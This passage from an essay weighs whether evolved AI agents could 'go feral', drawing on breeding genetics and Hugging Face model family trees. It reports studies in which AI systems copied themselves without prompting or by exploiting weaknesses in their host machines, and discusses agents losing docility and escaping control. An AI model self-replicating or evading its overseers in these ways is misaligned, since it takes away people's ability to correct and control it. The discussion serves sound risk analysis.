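The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes how close the danger is. *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, describes today's AI development as domestication but accepts that systems that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could pose a grave danger. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies to Müller and colleagues, who say that the Darwin Gödel Machine is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. He points out that people chose the benchmarks that decided which of its agents had offspring. He also notes that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control.

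The chess example is weaker than it looks, since a chess program can do nothing but play chess. The agents in question write code and run commands, and those skills are also useful for getting around restrictions. Breeders have a way to state the disagreement. When they select for one trait, another changes along with it, by the amount

R₂ = b × R₁

where R₁ is the response in the selected trait and b is the average inherited difference in the second trait for each unit of inherited difference in the first. For dairy cows, Müller and colleagues in effect claim that b is near zero when the first trait is milk yield and the second is the ability to escape control. For AI agents, they claim that it is positive, while Boudry claims that greater ability brings no drive to escape. Researchers could estimate b from archives of evolved agents by measuring both traits in many related agents.

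In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge an AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, for example, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time. They also cite recent studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them. They concede that this ability didn't result from evolution, but they think it could open the way to an ecosystem. Part of their case rests on the precautionary principle, which gives a reason to act under uncertainty but doesn't show how near the danger is.

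A reader's comment on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because earlier breeding limits what they can become. AI systems bred for docility might likewise keep much of it after escaping control. But the fall in SE-Agent's refusals suggests that present systems can lose docility much faster than dogs do.

Nobody has yet defined the exact boundary between breeding and an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds, and they propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve.

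### The family trees of released models

Müller and colleagues consider openly published models the best present-day candidate for something between the two scenarios. Anyone can copy and modify these models, and thousands of users with different aims decide which versions spread. Boudry answers that these users are still breeders despite their number, like the medieval farmers whose separate choices produced crop varieties.

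*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides data for testing the comparison. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, and links each derived model to its parents. The main ways to derive a model are fine-tuning (further training on new data), quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory), adding a small trained module, and merging several models.

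One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. Only two of the original model's 18 children had children of their own, which resembles the early loss of most lineages in evolutionary searches. But 13 of the 18 were quantizations, which developers usually make for use rather than as a basis for further work. The other five were fine-tuned models, including both of the children with descendants.

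Laufer and colleagues treated each model's published description as its DNA and measured how similar the descriptions were. Members of a family resembled one another more than randomly chosen models did, so traits are inherited. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If a parent has ten labels and each child changes three at random, a child shares seven labels with its parent and about five with its sibling. Siblings can be closer only if different developers tend to make the same changes.

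The changes also had a direction. Licences drifted from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones, sometimes in conflict with the parent model's licence. Models that supported many languages gave way to models that listed only English, and documentation became shorter and was more often automatically generated. In Price's framework, much of this change comes from the difference between parents and their own children, as it does when a prompt steers a language model's mutations.

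The licence findings partly support Müller and colleagues. A company that publishes a model under strict terms can't count on those terms carrying over to its descendants, and the same could be true of safety training. But licences are labels that developers enter, and Laufer and colleagues did not compare the models' weights or behaviour. Fine-tuned siblings may also look alike partly because they carry a tag naming the same parent.

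The trends fit Boudry's picture of many breeders better than they fit Tierra. People made these copies and chose the changes, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits produced the drift. It is unclear whether selection played any part, because licences would drift the same way if every model had equally many descendants and developers preferred permissive terms. To detect selection, researchers would have to show that models with a given trait leave more descendants than comparable models without it.

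The biological analogy is weak in other ways too. A published model doesn't disappear when a rival spreads. A merged model can inherit from several parents, which is why Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of siblings. Companies can also train a new base model from scratch and start a new tree, whereas biological evolution must modify a living ancestor. Users can therefore avoid a flaw inherited by every member of one family by switching to another family, as long as its developers didn't reproduce the flaw through the same data or tests.
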